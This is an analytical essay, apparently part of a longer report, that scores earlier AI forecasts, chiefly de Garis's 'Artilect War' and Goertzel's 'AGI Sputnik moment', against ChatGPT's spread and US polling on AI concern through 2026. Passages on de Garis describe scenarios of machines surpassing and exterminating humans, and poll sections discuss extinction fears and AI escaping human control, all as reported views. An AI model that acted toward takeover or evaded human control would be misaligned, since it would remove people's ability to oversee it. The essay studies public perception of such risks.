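# How earlier AI scenarios anticipated, or missed, the ChatGPT shock and the public reaction

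## The release of ChatGPT and how to score a forecast of it

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers written messages, on 30 November 2022. Within two months, tens of millions of people had used it. Novelists, computer scientists and forecasters had by then been describing the arrival of advanced AI for decades, many of them in scenarios, which are connected stories of how the future might go. Some of these scenarios include the public's reaction, describing whether people notice the machines early or late and whether they welcome, fear or ignore them.

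Readers can compare earlier AI scenarios with the public awakening that followed ChatGPT's release, a rapid rise, over months, in the share of ordinary people who use, discuss or worry about AI. The comparison requires a sound account of what happened and a rule for deciding what counts as a match. The most famous number in that account, 100 million users in two months, is an outside estimate, and people who knew OpenAI's own figures gave a much lower one.

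### What OpenAI released

A language model learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Without further training, it makes a poor conversation partner, since it may respond to a question with more questions. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early in 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to give answers the second model scored highly. OpenAI had already used this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for InstructGPT, a sibling model that follows written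 instructions.

One of OpenAI's own samples illustrates how ChatGPT differed from InstructGPT. When a user asks about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015, InstructGPT answers as if the visit happened and says he enjoyed it. ChatGPT points out that Columbus died in 1506, then offers to imagine the trip anyway. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT still sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, that slightly rewording a question could change its answer, and that it sometimes carried out harmful instructions.

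ChatGPT's launch did not look like that of a mass product. OpenAI called it a "research preview", made it free, asked for feedback, and ran a contest offering up to $500 of credit for the best reports of problems. The technology news site VentureBeat covered it that day as an "early demo", in an article that also discussed another new OpenAI model. OpenAI later wrote in *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* that the release had mostly targeted a small group of AI researchers and enthusiasts.

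Anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT after making an account. In the Time magazine article *How ChatGPT Managed to Grow Faster Than TikTok or Instagram*, Chow (2023) compared its text box to Google's. The underlying technology was several years old. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called ChatGPT "not particularly innovative" and traced it to the Transformer, a neural network design that Google had published in 2017. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Chow that most people in the field were surprised by ChatGPT's popularity because it contained no fundamental breakthrough. Chow attributes that popularity to OpenAI being the first to let the public play with such a system on a large scale, while Google and others held theirs back for fear of what they might produce. If that is right, the public reaction owed a great deal to free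 access and a simple page, and forecasters who expected it to follow from a scientific leap were looking for the wrong cause.

### How many people used it

The earliest figure for ChatGPT's use, a million users in five days, comes from OpenAI's executives. AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*, a fact-check by a research group that studies the future of AI, traces it to a single tweet by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted an account in The Atlantic that attributes it to a tweet by OpenAI's president. Both men had a product to promote, but AI Impacts saw no strong reason to doubt the number, and the traffic of the following weeks makes it look modest.

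The Swiss bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, according to *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023), which Reuters published at the start of February. UBS used data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. Similarweb put the January average at about 13 million unique visitors a day, more than double December's. The American think tank ITIF gives the UBS figure for the end of December as 57 million.

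That same week the New York Times published a much smaller number. Two people with knowledge of the figures told the paper that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. Willison (2023), quoting the passage on his blog, considered it much more reliable than the Similarweb-based estimate, because Similarweb infers traffic from data collected by some browser extensions.

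Part of the gap comes from definitions. Similarweb counts visitors to a web page, whereas OpenAI can count accounts. People who left at the sign-up form counted as visitors without becoming users, as did newcomers who found only the notice that ChatGPT was at capacity, which was common that winter. Someone who opened the site on a phone and again on a laptop may have counted twice. Similarweb's figures are also estimates, whereas OpenAI has its own logs. Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, which gives Similarweb's own account of the numbers, carries a disclaimer that the firm's data include estimations and extrapolations.

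Different definitions don't obviously explain the gap, though, because both sides also gave a figure for visits. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits, 4B Page Views* (2023) gives Similarweb's total for OpenAI's website in January as 667 million visits, or about 21 million a day. That is four times the five million a day that the newspaper's sources reported. Some of those visitors only wanted to read the announcement. Just under 30% of the visits came from searches, and 73% of those landed on the launch post. Excluding every visit that landed there from a search still leaves about 17 million a day. Perhaps OpenAI counted a visit only when somebody logged in, or perhaps Similarweb's extrapolation was too high, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

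OpenAI's later figures neither confirm nor refute the January estimate, because the company came to prefer counting weekly users, which leaves out anyone who uses ChatGPT only every second or third week. It reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a figure that Windows Central repeated when the count reached 300 million a year later. Willison (2024) quoted a press report that, according to OpenAI's internal documents, the company's services had about 350 million monthly users in June 2024, "up from around 100 million in March". The year of that March is unclear. If it was 2024, the monthly count was no higher than the weekly count four months earlier, which is hard to believe. If it was 2023, OpenAI's own records put the 100 million only two months later than UBS did.

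The record is firmer from 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses OpenAI's own usage data. Six of its seven authors had an OpenAI affiliation, so the figures still come from the company, but they are much more detailed than earlier ones. The paper reports that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages each week. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. Chatterji and colleagues know of no earlier technology that spread worldwide as fast.

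Growth has continued since. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. In July it passed a billion active users across all its products, later than it had expected, according to CTV News. The latest figure for ChatGPT alone, from a press briefing in early December 2026, is about 1.2 billion weekly users. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 100 million paid subscriptions.

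The claim that ChatGPT is the fastest-growing application in history is more doubtful than its user numbers. UBS analysts wrote only that they could not recall faster growth in a consumer internet app. Reporters presented this as a record, and OpenAI now describes itself as the fastest technology platform to reach 100 million users. AI Impacts looked for counterexamples and found that Pokémon GO, a 2016 mobile game, grew substantially faster. The check took one or two days, and its author warned of likely mistakes, but the gap between the two products was wide. In ChatGPT's favour, the author noted that news coverage had built up expectations for Pokémon GO for months before its release, while a search for articles mentioning ChatGPT before its launch found none.

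ChatGPT had about a million users within a week and at least 30 million, possibly as many as 100 million, after two months. Within a year it had 100 million weekly users. It was among the fastest-spreading consumer products ever, but it is safer not to call its growth a record. The disputed two-month range hardly matters for judging old forecasts, because 30 million users is already mass use and no scenario from before 2022 is precise enough for the difference to change its score.

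### Five points and four scores

A scenario can be right about the public in one respect and wrong in another, and a single verdict would hide the difference. We therefore score each scenario on five points: how AI reaches people, how quickly the public reacts, how widespread the reaction is, whether it includes worry about AI, and whether it lasts.

Each scenario gets one of four scores on each point. It is a hit if the writer describes what happened clearly enough that a reader at the time could have taken it as a prediction. It is a partial if the writer describes the right kind of thing but gets its extent wrong or limits it to one part of the public. It is a miss if the writer describes something incompatible with what happened, or builds a plot that depends on it not happening. It is silent if the writer doesn't address the point.

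An invented example shows how the scores work. Suppose a story from 2010 is set in 2040. A hospital chain installs a program that diagnoses patients better than its doctors. A television report makes the program famous, and ten weeks later the whole country is arguing about it. Doctors and nurses fear for their jobs, while everyone else is delighted. The story ends that spring.

| Point | What a hit requires | Score of the invented story |
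|---|---|---|
| Route | AI reaches the public through a general consumer product | Miss: the program is a specialist tool inside hospitals |
| Speed | The reaction builds within months of first contact | Hit: ten weeks |
| Breadth | Ordinary people take notice in large numbers, beyond experts, investors and officials | Hit: the whole country argues about it |
| Risk concern | People worry about AI itself, and not only about the firm or country that owns it | Partial: the worry stays within one profession |
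| Persistence | The reaction lasts for a year or more | Silent: the story stops too early |

The story's date of 2040 does not lower its score, because speed here means the time between the public's first contact with the technology and its reaction. Predicting the year a machine will be able to do something is a different skill, and a writer can be wrong about that by decades and still understand how crowds behave.

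Using polls to score forecasts of risk concern requires distinguishing concern from salience. Concern is what people express when a pollster asks whether AI worries them, while salience is how high AI ranks among the issues they name without prompting. Someone can be quite worried about AI when asked and never think about it when voting. A scenario in which people are uneasy about AI therefore counts as a hit only on concern. If they also march or vote on the issue, that is a claim about salience and needs separate evidence.

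The one-year threshold for persistence is a choice, but a shorter one would mislead, as the summer of 2023 shows. Similarweb estimated that traffic to ChatGPT's website fell by 9.7% in June and unique visitors by 5.7%. Fortune (2023), which published the estimates, suggested that people might be getting a little tired of chatbots. Anyone grading forecasts that July could have marked down every writer who expected the excitement to last, yet by November OpenAI was reporting 100 million users a week.

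A scenario's failure to mention something should not count as a wrong forecast. A thriller that follows three engineers through one night, for example, has no reason to mention public opinion. It is just as easy to mistake a hint for a prediction, because a reader who already knows about ChatGPT can find hints of it in almost any story with a talking computer. If many writers omit the same point, that is evidence of what they thought worth describing, but it does not show that they expected the opposite.

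### Why a story is not a probability

A common way to grade forecasts given as probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A single score is weak evidence of how careful a forecaster is, but the average over a hundred forecasts separates careful forecasters from careless ones, because when a careful forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen.

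This kind of scoring doesn't work for a scenario that its author offers as one possible path, because the author gives no probability to score and usually writes only one story, while the method needs a hundred forecasts. Each detail added to a story also makes the whole less likely. Suppose a writer makes five independent claims about the public and has an 80% chance of being right on each. The chance of being right on all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so even a writer who knows the subject this well should expect the complete story to fail about two times in three. Its failure as a whole is therefore weak evidence against the writer. A single correct detail is also only weak evidence in the writer's favour, since a vivid story contains enough details for some to come true by luck.

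For the same reason, adding the five scores into a total would be a mistake. The total would have to include a number for anything a scenario didn't mention, and it would make a description of where the scenario matched events look like a measurement of skill.

Whether the writer could have done better is a separate question, which depends on what they could have known at the time. Only the text as it stood before 30 November 2022 counts, without later corrections. Suppose two writers, one in 2005 and one in 2021, both expected the public to take a decade to adopt a new AI product. Both were wrong about the speed, but the 2005 writer's mistake is much easier to excuse because there was almost no base rate, or record of how fast similar things had happened before. The 2021 writer had one to start from. When AI Impacts plotted the early growth of popular apps, the later ones tended to grow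 faster than the earlier ones, and Pokémon GO had shown in 2016 how fast a phone game could spread.

Knowing the technology was evidently not enough to foresee what happened. Mitchell knew it well and was surprised, and in a betting pool among OpenAI's own staff the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users. Correct forecasts need to be judged just as carefully, because a writer may predict the public's reaction for a reason that had nothing to do with what happened. Such a success is little evidence that the next forecast will be right. The correct forecasts to learn from are those that gave a reason which turned out to be the actual cause.

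## Public concern and backlash from 2023 to 2026

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Their answers are the best evidence on whether ChatGPT made people worry about AI, and for how long. The share who were more concerned than excited rose by 14 percentage points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has stayed within two points of that new level since.

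### A jump between two polls

The table gives the whole series from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The figures for the two age groups come from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the share of adults who have ever used ChatGPT comes from separate surveys in Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). All figures are percentages.

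| Field dates | More concerned | Equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 | Have used ChatGPT (same year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 Nov 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 | – |
| 12–18 Dec 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 | – |
| 31 Jul–6 Aug 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 | 18 |
| 12–18 Aug 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 | 23 |
| 9–15 Jun 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 | 34 |
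| 22–28 Jun 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 | 44 |

Interviews for the second wave began twelve days after ChatGPT's release. Concern stood at 38%, one point above the figure for November 2021. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 question used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave speech and picture recognition as examples. Still, if the launch itself had frightened people, the second wave should have shown some sign of it, and it didn't. Most Americans had not yet tried the chatbot, and many had probably not heard of it.

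By the start of August 2023, 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* draws on 11,201 interviews, far too many for sampling error to explain the increase. Alec Tyson, an associate director at the Center, told TechNewsWorld it was "a notable shift in public opinion." The share who felt both emotions equally fell by ten points, and the share who were mainly excited fell by five. These are net changes, so some people may have gone straight from excitement to worry.

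Public alarm grew more slowly than in scenarios where people take fright within days of first contact, but faster than in those where alarm takes years to build. The share of adults who are concerned has stayed at half or more for three years, well past the one-year threshold. In 2023 it was reasonable to expect the worry to fade with the novelty, as worry about covid had.

### The events of 2023

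The next wave came seven and a half months after the one in December 2022, and nearly all the public events that people associate with the AI scare happened between the two.

Schools reacted first. In early January 2023, New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks because it worried about wrong answers and the effect on learning. Other districts did the same, but New York dropped its ban in May. Monmouth University (2023) polled 805 adults by telephone in late January and found that 60% had heard of products like ChatGPT and 65% thought it very likely that students would cheat with them.

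At the end of March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders signed it. On 31 March Italy's data protection authority announced that it had barred OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data, because it saw no legal basis for training a model on that data and no check on users' ages. OpenAI cut off access from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. On 3 April YouGov (2023), an online polling company, asked 20,810 US adults about the letter's proposal. It found that 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, including 41% who supported it strongly.

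On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern neural networks, had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike the next day. Pay was the main dispute, but their union also wanted limits on the studios' use of AI, and the contract that ended the strike in September included some. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

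Some people later saw these events as the "fire alarm" for AI that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had said would never sound, but the protesters had different concerns. The schools objected to cheating, the Italian regulator to the handling of personal data, and the writers to a threat to their livelihood. Only the letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement were mainly about AI escaping human control. The public's priorities were closer to those of the schools and the writers. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys from that year, lists misinformation and deepfakes, automation, and surveillance as the public's main worries, ahead of loss of control. A story in which ordinary people fear for their jobs and privacy therefore matches more of what happened than one in which they fear only a machine uprising.

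### What people said about extinction

Several pollsters asked about extinction directly in 2023 and got high numbers, which need careful handling.

Monmouth University asked how worried people were that intelligent machines might one day endanger humanity's survival. About 55% were very or somewhat worried, up from 44% when it asked the same question in April 2015. The margin of error was wide, at 5.7 points, but an eleven-point difference is still hard to attribute to chance. However, the polls were nearly eight years apart, so much of the rise may have come before ChatGPT existed.

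In YouGov's poll of 3 April, 19% of respondents were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Critics objected that the extinction question came right after one about AI overtaking human intelligence and another that quoted the pause letter's warning of "profound risks". YouGov accepted the criticism and ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. It dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question after the extinction one, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI among nine possible causes. The total was again 46%, so the order of the questions had not inflated the first result.

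The second poll also gives reasons to doubt how much that 46% means. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. Only 43% were concerned about humanity ending from any cause, a lower share than for AI alone, which would be impossible if everyone answered consistently. YouGov's explanation is that naming a particular cause makes people more likely to report concern. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

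The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, surveyed Americans before and after ChatGPT's release (Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli, 2024). It used nationally representative samples, once in 2021 and twice in 2023, with 3,500 people in all. On three items about how harmful AI might be, respondents in 2023 saw more harm than those in 2021, which is consistent with the jump in concern that the Pew Research Center measured. About 48% of respondents in 2023 agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction, but there is no earlier figure for comparison because the 2021 survey didn't include that question.

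Vaguer wording produced even higher figures. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in May, summarised by Reason, 61% believed AI could threaten the future of civilisation. When Quinnipiac University asked people to choose between AI threatening humanity and helping it, 54% chose the threat and 31% the help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. Answers varied widely when pollsters asked for a probability. AI Impacts cites one survey in which the median respondent put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and another in which the median was 15%. The pattern by age also reversed between polls. In Monmouth's telephone poll, worry about human existence was higher among those 55 and over (61%) than among those under 35 (46%), while in YouGov's online poll adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65 (60% against 30%).

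Many ordinary people told pollsters they feared a catastrophe from AI, so a forecast that they would was right. But the poll answers are too unstable to give much support to a forecast that most people would come to expect such a catastrophe.

### Use, news coverage or expert warnings

People may have grown more concerned about AI because they tried the chatbots, because news coverage surged, or because eminent scientists warned them about it. Earlier scenarios that predicted the alarm can also be checked for whether they predicted any of these causes.

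Use looks like the weakest of the three. Only 18% of US adults had ever used ChatGPT in 2023, so nearly four in five users would have had to become "more concerned" to raise the national figure by 14 points on their own. Concern then held steady while the share who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44% by early 2026. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, shows that the share who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. YouGov did find in April 2023 that 63% of frequent users of AI tools feared AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. But young adults were both the most likely to use these tools and, in that poll, the most likely to be afraid, so age could account for much of the difference.

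News coverage is harder to dismiss as a cause. According to Pew findings reprinted by OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, the share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose by seven points between the two waves, to 33%. Concern rose by 16 points in that group, to 47%, and by 19 points among those who had heard only "a little", to 58%. Because the better-informed group was less concerned, its growth should have slightly lowered the national figure. A larger audience for AI news therefore can't explain the rise, though a change in what the news contained could. Monmouth's finding supports this, since people who followed AI news closely were about as worried for the human race as those who had heard little or nothing.

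The argument that the warnings caused the jump rests on timing. At the end of January 2023, when tens of millions of people had already used ChatGPT, 41% of Monmouth's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good to society, compared with 42% in 2015. If general opinion had still not become more negative by then, the jump probably came between February and July, a period that included the letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. This inference assumes that answers to two pollsters' different questions move together, which they may not. Other events in those months, including the release of GPT-4 in March, could also explain the jump.

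A small experiment, however, found no clear sign that reading about the letter raised support for a pause. In its second April poll, YouGov randomly split its sample into three groups of roughly 330 people. Support for a six-month pause was 57% in the group that read a plain question, 61% in the group that first read about the letter, its 1,000 signatories and their fears, and 60% in the group that read both the fears and the critics' reply. With groups of that size, these differences could easily be chance. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 adults on 14 April to check and extend YouGov's work, found somewhat lower support, at 51%, after respondents had read arguments from both sides. A sentence in a questionnaire is weaker exposure than that spring's television coverage, and some respondents already knew about the letter.

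The timing suggests that something in the spring of 2023 is more likely than ChatGPT's launch to explain the rise in public concern. It can't be used to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the news coverage, because most people heard the warnings through the news. A monthly poll with constant wording might have separated the two, but the Pew series has no wave between mid-December 2022 and the end of July 2023.

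### Concern without salience

All of these pollsters named AI and asked how people felt about it. Gallup, another American polling company, instead asks an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People can give several answers. In Gallup (2026), a telephone poll of 1,200 adults in July, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, 11% the economy and 11% the cost of living. The nearest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology", and fewer than one in 200 people gave an answer in that category. Between January and July it reached 1% only in April, and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows it no higher into the autumn.

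Gallup has no separate category for AI, so some worries about it may be counted under other categories. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might say "unemployment". But only 1% named unemployment in July, and another 4% gave answers that Gallup filed under "other". Even if all of them had AI in mind, which is very unlikely, they would make up about 5% of respondents.

Americans expressed much more concern when asked about AI directly. When Pauketat and colleagues asked them in 2023 whether AI safety was among the most important issues in the world, 72% agreed. That same year, according to AI Impacts, fewer than 1% considered AI the most important political issue. The same people can give both answers, because they can agree that a problem is serious without ranking it above rent or immigration. The Gallup figure is the relevant one for judging scenarios that include mass protests or elections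 in which AI is the deciding issue.

Forecasters have tried to predict when this would change. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers put dates and probabilities on future events, *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States* (2023) opened in May 2023, between Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. Its median forecast was 26 April 2026 with 73 forecasters and 8 December 2026 with 77. A linked Metaculus question from December 2024, *When AI concern go mainstream in US*, had a median of January 2026. These late dates imply that the 2023 jump in concern had not met the question's test for "mainstream", and that forecasters expected concern to rise further. Expectations for Gallup's narrower technology category were more modest. In Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* (2025), ten forecasters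 put it at 1.24% for the end of 2025.

AI appears to have low salience outside the United States too. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) explains that Gallup asked people in 107 countries in 2025 to name their nation's most important problem, with about 1,000 respondents aged 15 and over in each. The main themes in Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) were the economy, work, governance and safety. The American figures on concern are a poor guide to the rest of the world. *Public Perception of AI* (2024), which reviews surveys from several countries, finds that people in emerging and Asian markets tend to see AI more favourably and people in Western countries more negatively. ChatGPT has users across the world, but the decline in public opinion of AI after its release is best documented in the United States, and a scenario in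 which all of humanity turns against AI together would exaggerate the backlash.

### The backlash of 2026

National concern about AI has been flat since 2023, but the trend differs by age. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, the first time a majority of them were more concerned than excited. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. McClain and Park connect young adults' concern with work. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs. A slight majority of all its respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

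Young adults are also among the heaviest users. In February 2026, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older people. The same generation both embraces and rejects the technology, whereas scenario writers have tended to imagine people doing one or the other. Americans in general also do both. In the Pew Research Center's February survey, 30% thought using chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought it hurt, but 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to be good.

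By 2026 the most common complaint about AI was that it was developing too fast. The Pew Research Center found in February that 63% of respondents held this view. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and three weeks later found majorities among Democrats, Republicans and independents. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in the last week of September, in which 64% said development was too fast and 8% said it was too slow. The questions were worded too differently to establish a trend, but nothing in these results suggests a new surge in concern during the year.

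In the September poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which reported the results, describes the risk of AI evading human control as an increasingly pressing concern, one that heads of AI companies had raised in calling for a slowdown. People have also protested in the street, though the group pictured in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, is small.

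Much of the anger that reached politics was about the large data centres that AI companies need, which use a great deal of electricity. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed one. Support dropped to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% at $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29% named higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses. This opposition counts only partly as worry about AI itself, because the same people might object to any industrial plant that raised their bills.

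Data centres became a prominent subject in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too quickly. Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI, with 23% of adults trusting the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Most adults (67%) disapproved of President Trump's handling of it.

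## De Garis and Goertzel: forecasts that the public would wake up

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains in Japan and later in China, argued from 1989 that world politics would come to divide over whether people should build machines far more intelligent than themselves. He called such machines artilects, short for "artificial intellects". He made the case in a 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, and condensed it in a 2008 paper with the same title. His scenario begins with families buying household robots and ends in a war that kills billions of people. The arrival of ChatGPT is a first test of the scenario's early stage.

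### From household robots to war

De Garis expected neuroscientists to work out how the brain's circuits produce intelligence, and engineers to copy those circuits in hardware. The first results in ordinary life would be "genuinely useful household robots" and other domestic appliances with artificial brains. He thought the industry making them would become the world's largest, and that its products would get smarter every year.

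De Garis expected this yearly improvement to wake the public up. People surrounded by clever machines would start to ask whether robots would match and then surpass human intelligence, whether anyone should set an upper limit, and what would happen to humans as the second most intelligent species. He believed in 2008 that this debate had already started in China and the English-speaking countries, but he admitted that it was still mostly confined to technical people and that philosophers had barely noticed it. As the gap in IQ between robots and humans narrowed, he expected everyone else to join the debate, the tone to become less polite, and political parties to form around it.

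The parties would grow out of three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects and see doing so as the next step in evolution, almost as a religion. Terrans oppose building them because an artilect might come to regard humans as pests and wipe them out. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. De Garis expected the Terrans to treat Cyborgs as enemies too, since the added parts would soon do nearly all the thinking. He told Bruno Bayley in a Vice interview that a grain of sand storing one bit on each atom would have about a billion times the computing power of a human brain.

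In the story, alarm then becomes panic. Assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies, and arsonists burn robot factories. The Terrans realise they can win only while humans are still the stronger side, so they seize a world government and start to exterminate the other two camps, but the Cosmists have read the same arguments and armed themselves.

De Garis's dates were loose. In 1989 he expected the question of whether to allow artilects to be on many people's minds sometime between 2009 and 2039. By 2008 he placed the world government around the middle of the century and the war near the end of the century. He estimated the war's death toll by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, from one million in the Napoleonic wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Such a graph can at most suggest how deadly a war would be if it happened, not whether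 people will fight one over AI.

De Garis was more exact about how far machines could surpass people. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal at up to 10 bits per second, for a total of up to 10¹⁶ bits per second. He calculated that a handheld device using single atoms as switches could reach 10⁴⁰, or 10²⁴ times as much. But he noted that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to the brain's rate and still far from intelligent. Raw speed therefore can't be used to predict when ordinary people would see the gap closing, and his forecast about the public depends on that timing.

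### How de Garis scores

| Point | What de Garis expected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Robots and appliances with artificial brains, sold to households | Partial |
| Speed | Alarm that builds over years of product improvements | Miss |
| Breadth | A debate that spreads from specialists to the general public | Hit |
| Risk concern | Fear that machines will overtake humanity and destroy it | Hit |
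| Persistence | Alarm that lasts for decades | Hit |

De Garis was right that people would meet advanced AI as something they could use at home. He expected it to have a body and to come out of brain science, but the public first met it as a text chatbot trained on written language. This probably explains why he expected it to spread more slowly than it did. A robot has to be manufactured, shipped and paid for, and a household might replace it only every few years. ChatGPT was a free web page, so it could spread within weeks.

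He was most accurate about the order of events. He told Bayley that he rejected the *Terminator* scenario of humans fighting machines because "people will become alarmed before the machines get really smart". By August 2023, when chatbots still made up facts and failed at simple arithmetic, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI. His forecast of public concern was only partly right, however, because he described only the fear of losing control of the machines, which was not the public's main worry.

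De Garis predicted more than public concern. He wrote that the issue would dominate global politics, but its salience was still very low in 2026. Nothing like the war he predicted has happened so far, and neither of the two large American parties has become Terran or Cosmist. These predictions haven't failed yet, since he gave them until late in the century, but nothing in the public reaction to ChatGPT makes them look more likely.

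De Garis had a little polling evidence. At the end of his talks he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, and the votes usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60. He took the even split as a sign that the conflict would be especially bitter. But he also observed that most people, himself included, were torn between awe at what artilects could become and horror at the prospect of war. People who are torn are less likely to fight, so his observation could equally mean that the public would worry for years without taking sides, which seems closer to American opinion since 2023.

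De Garis's mechanism is the part of his forecast that the evidence supports least. If alarm depends on how close machines come to human ability, it should have kept rising after 2023, because AI systems improved enormously over the next three years. But concern among American adults as a whole hardly changed. It did grow among those under 30, but they worried about jobs rather than about which species would be in charge. Most of the people who became worried in 2023 had never used ChatGPT, so their alarm can't have come from living alongside the machines. A defender of de Garis could reply that progress is harder to see in chatbots than in robots. A household robot that learns to cook has visibly changed, while a much better chatbot still looks like a text box. That may be true, but it means that his forecast depended on the robots, and that his reason for predicting the fear had little to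 do with what caused it.

### Goertzel's Sputnik moment

The other early forecast was of a "Sputnik moment" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. According to *AGI Sputnik Moment*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, Ben Goertzel coined the phrase in a 2011 interview with de Garis. Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. The phrase refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, which showed the world that space technology worked and set off the space race.

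*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) gives the most careful definition of an AGI Sputnik moment. It is a technical achievement that makes it broadly evident to the public and policy makers that useful human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term. Before then, most people regard AGI as science fiction. An achievement could meet only part of this definition. It could convince nearly everybody that something less than human-level AGI is possible, or it could convince experts that AGI is possible while the public paid little attention.

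Outside AI, "Sputnik moment" usually refers to rivalry between countries. CSIS's *Bad Idea*, a commentary from an American think tank on defence and foreign policy, complains that pundits declare one whenever another country reaches a milestone that seems to show the United States falling behind. Goertzel had no foreign rival in mind. As LessWrong explains, his comparison concerns only the effect on non-specialists, who come to believe that AGI can be built. Yudkowsky's fire alarm would make it acceptable to act on the danger, whereas a Sputnik moment might make everyone want to build AGI sooner.

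Goertzel hoped for a convincing demonstration, which he expected to attract enough investment for AGI built by computer scientists to overtake rival approaches such as simulating the brain. He also wanted to use such a demonstration to raise money for OpenCog. De Garis, by contrast, thought people would be frightened to learn that thinking machines were possible.

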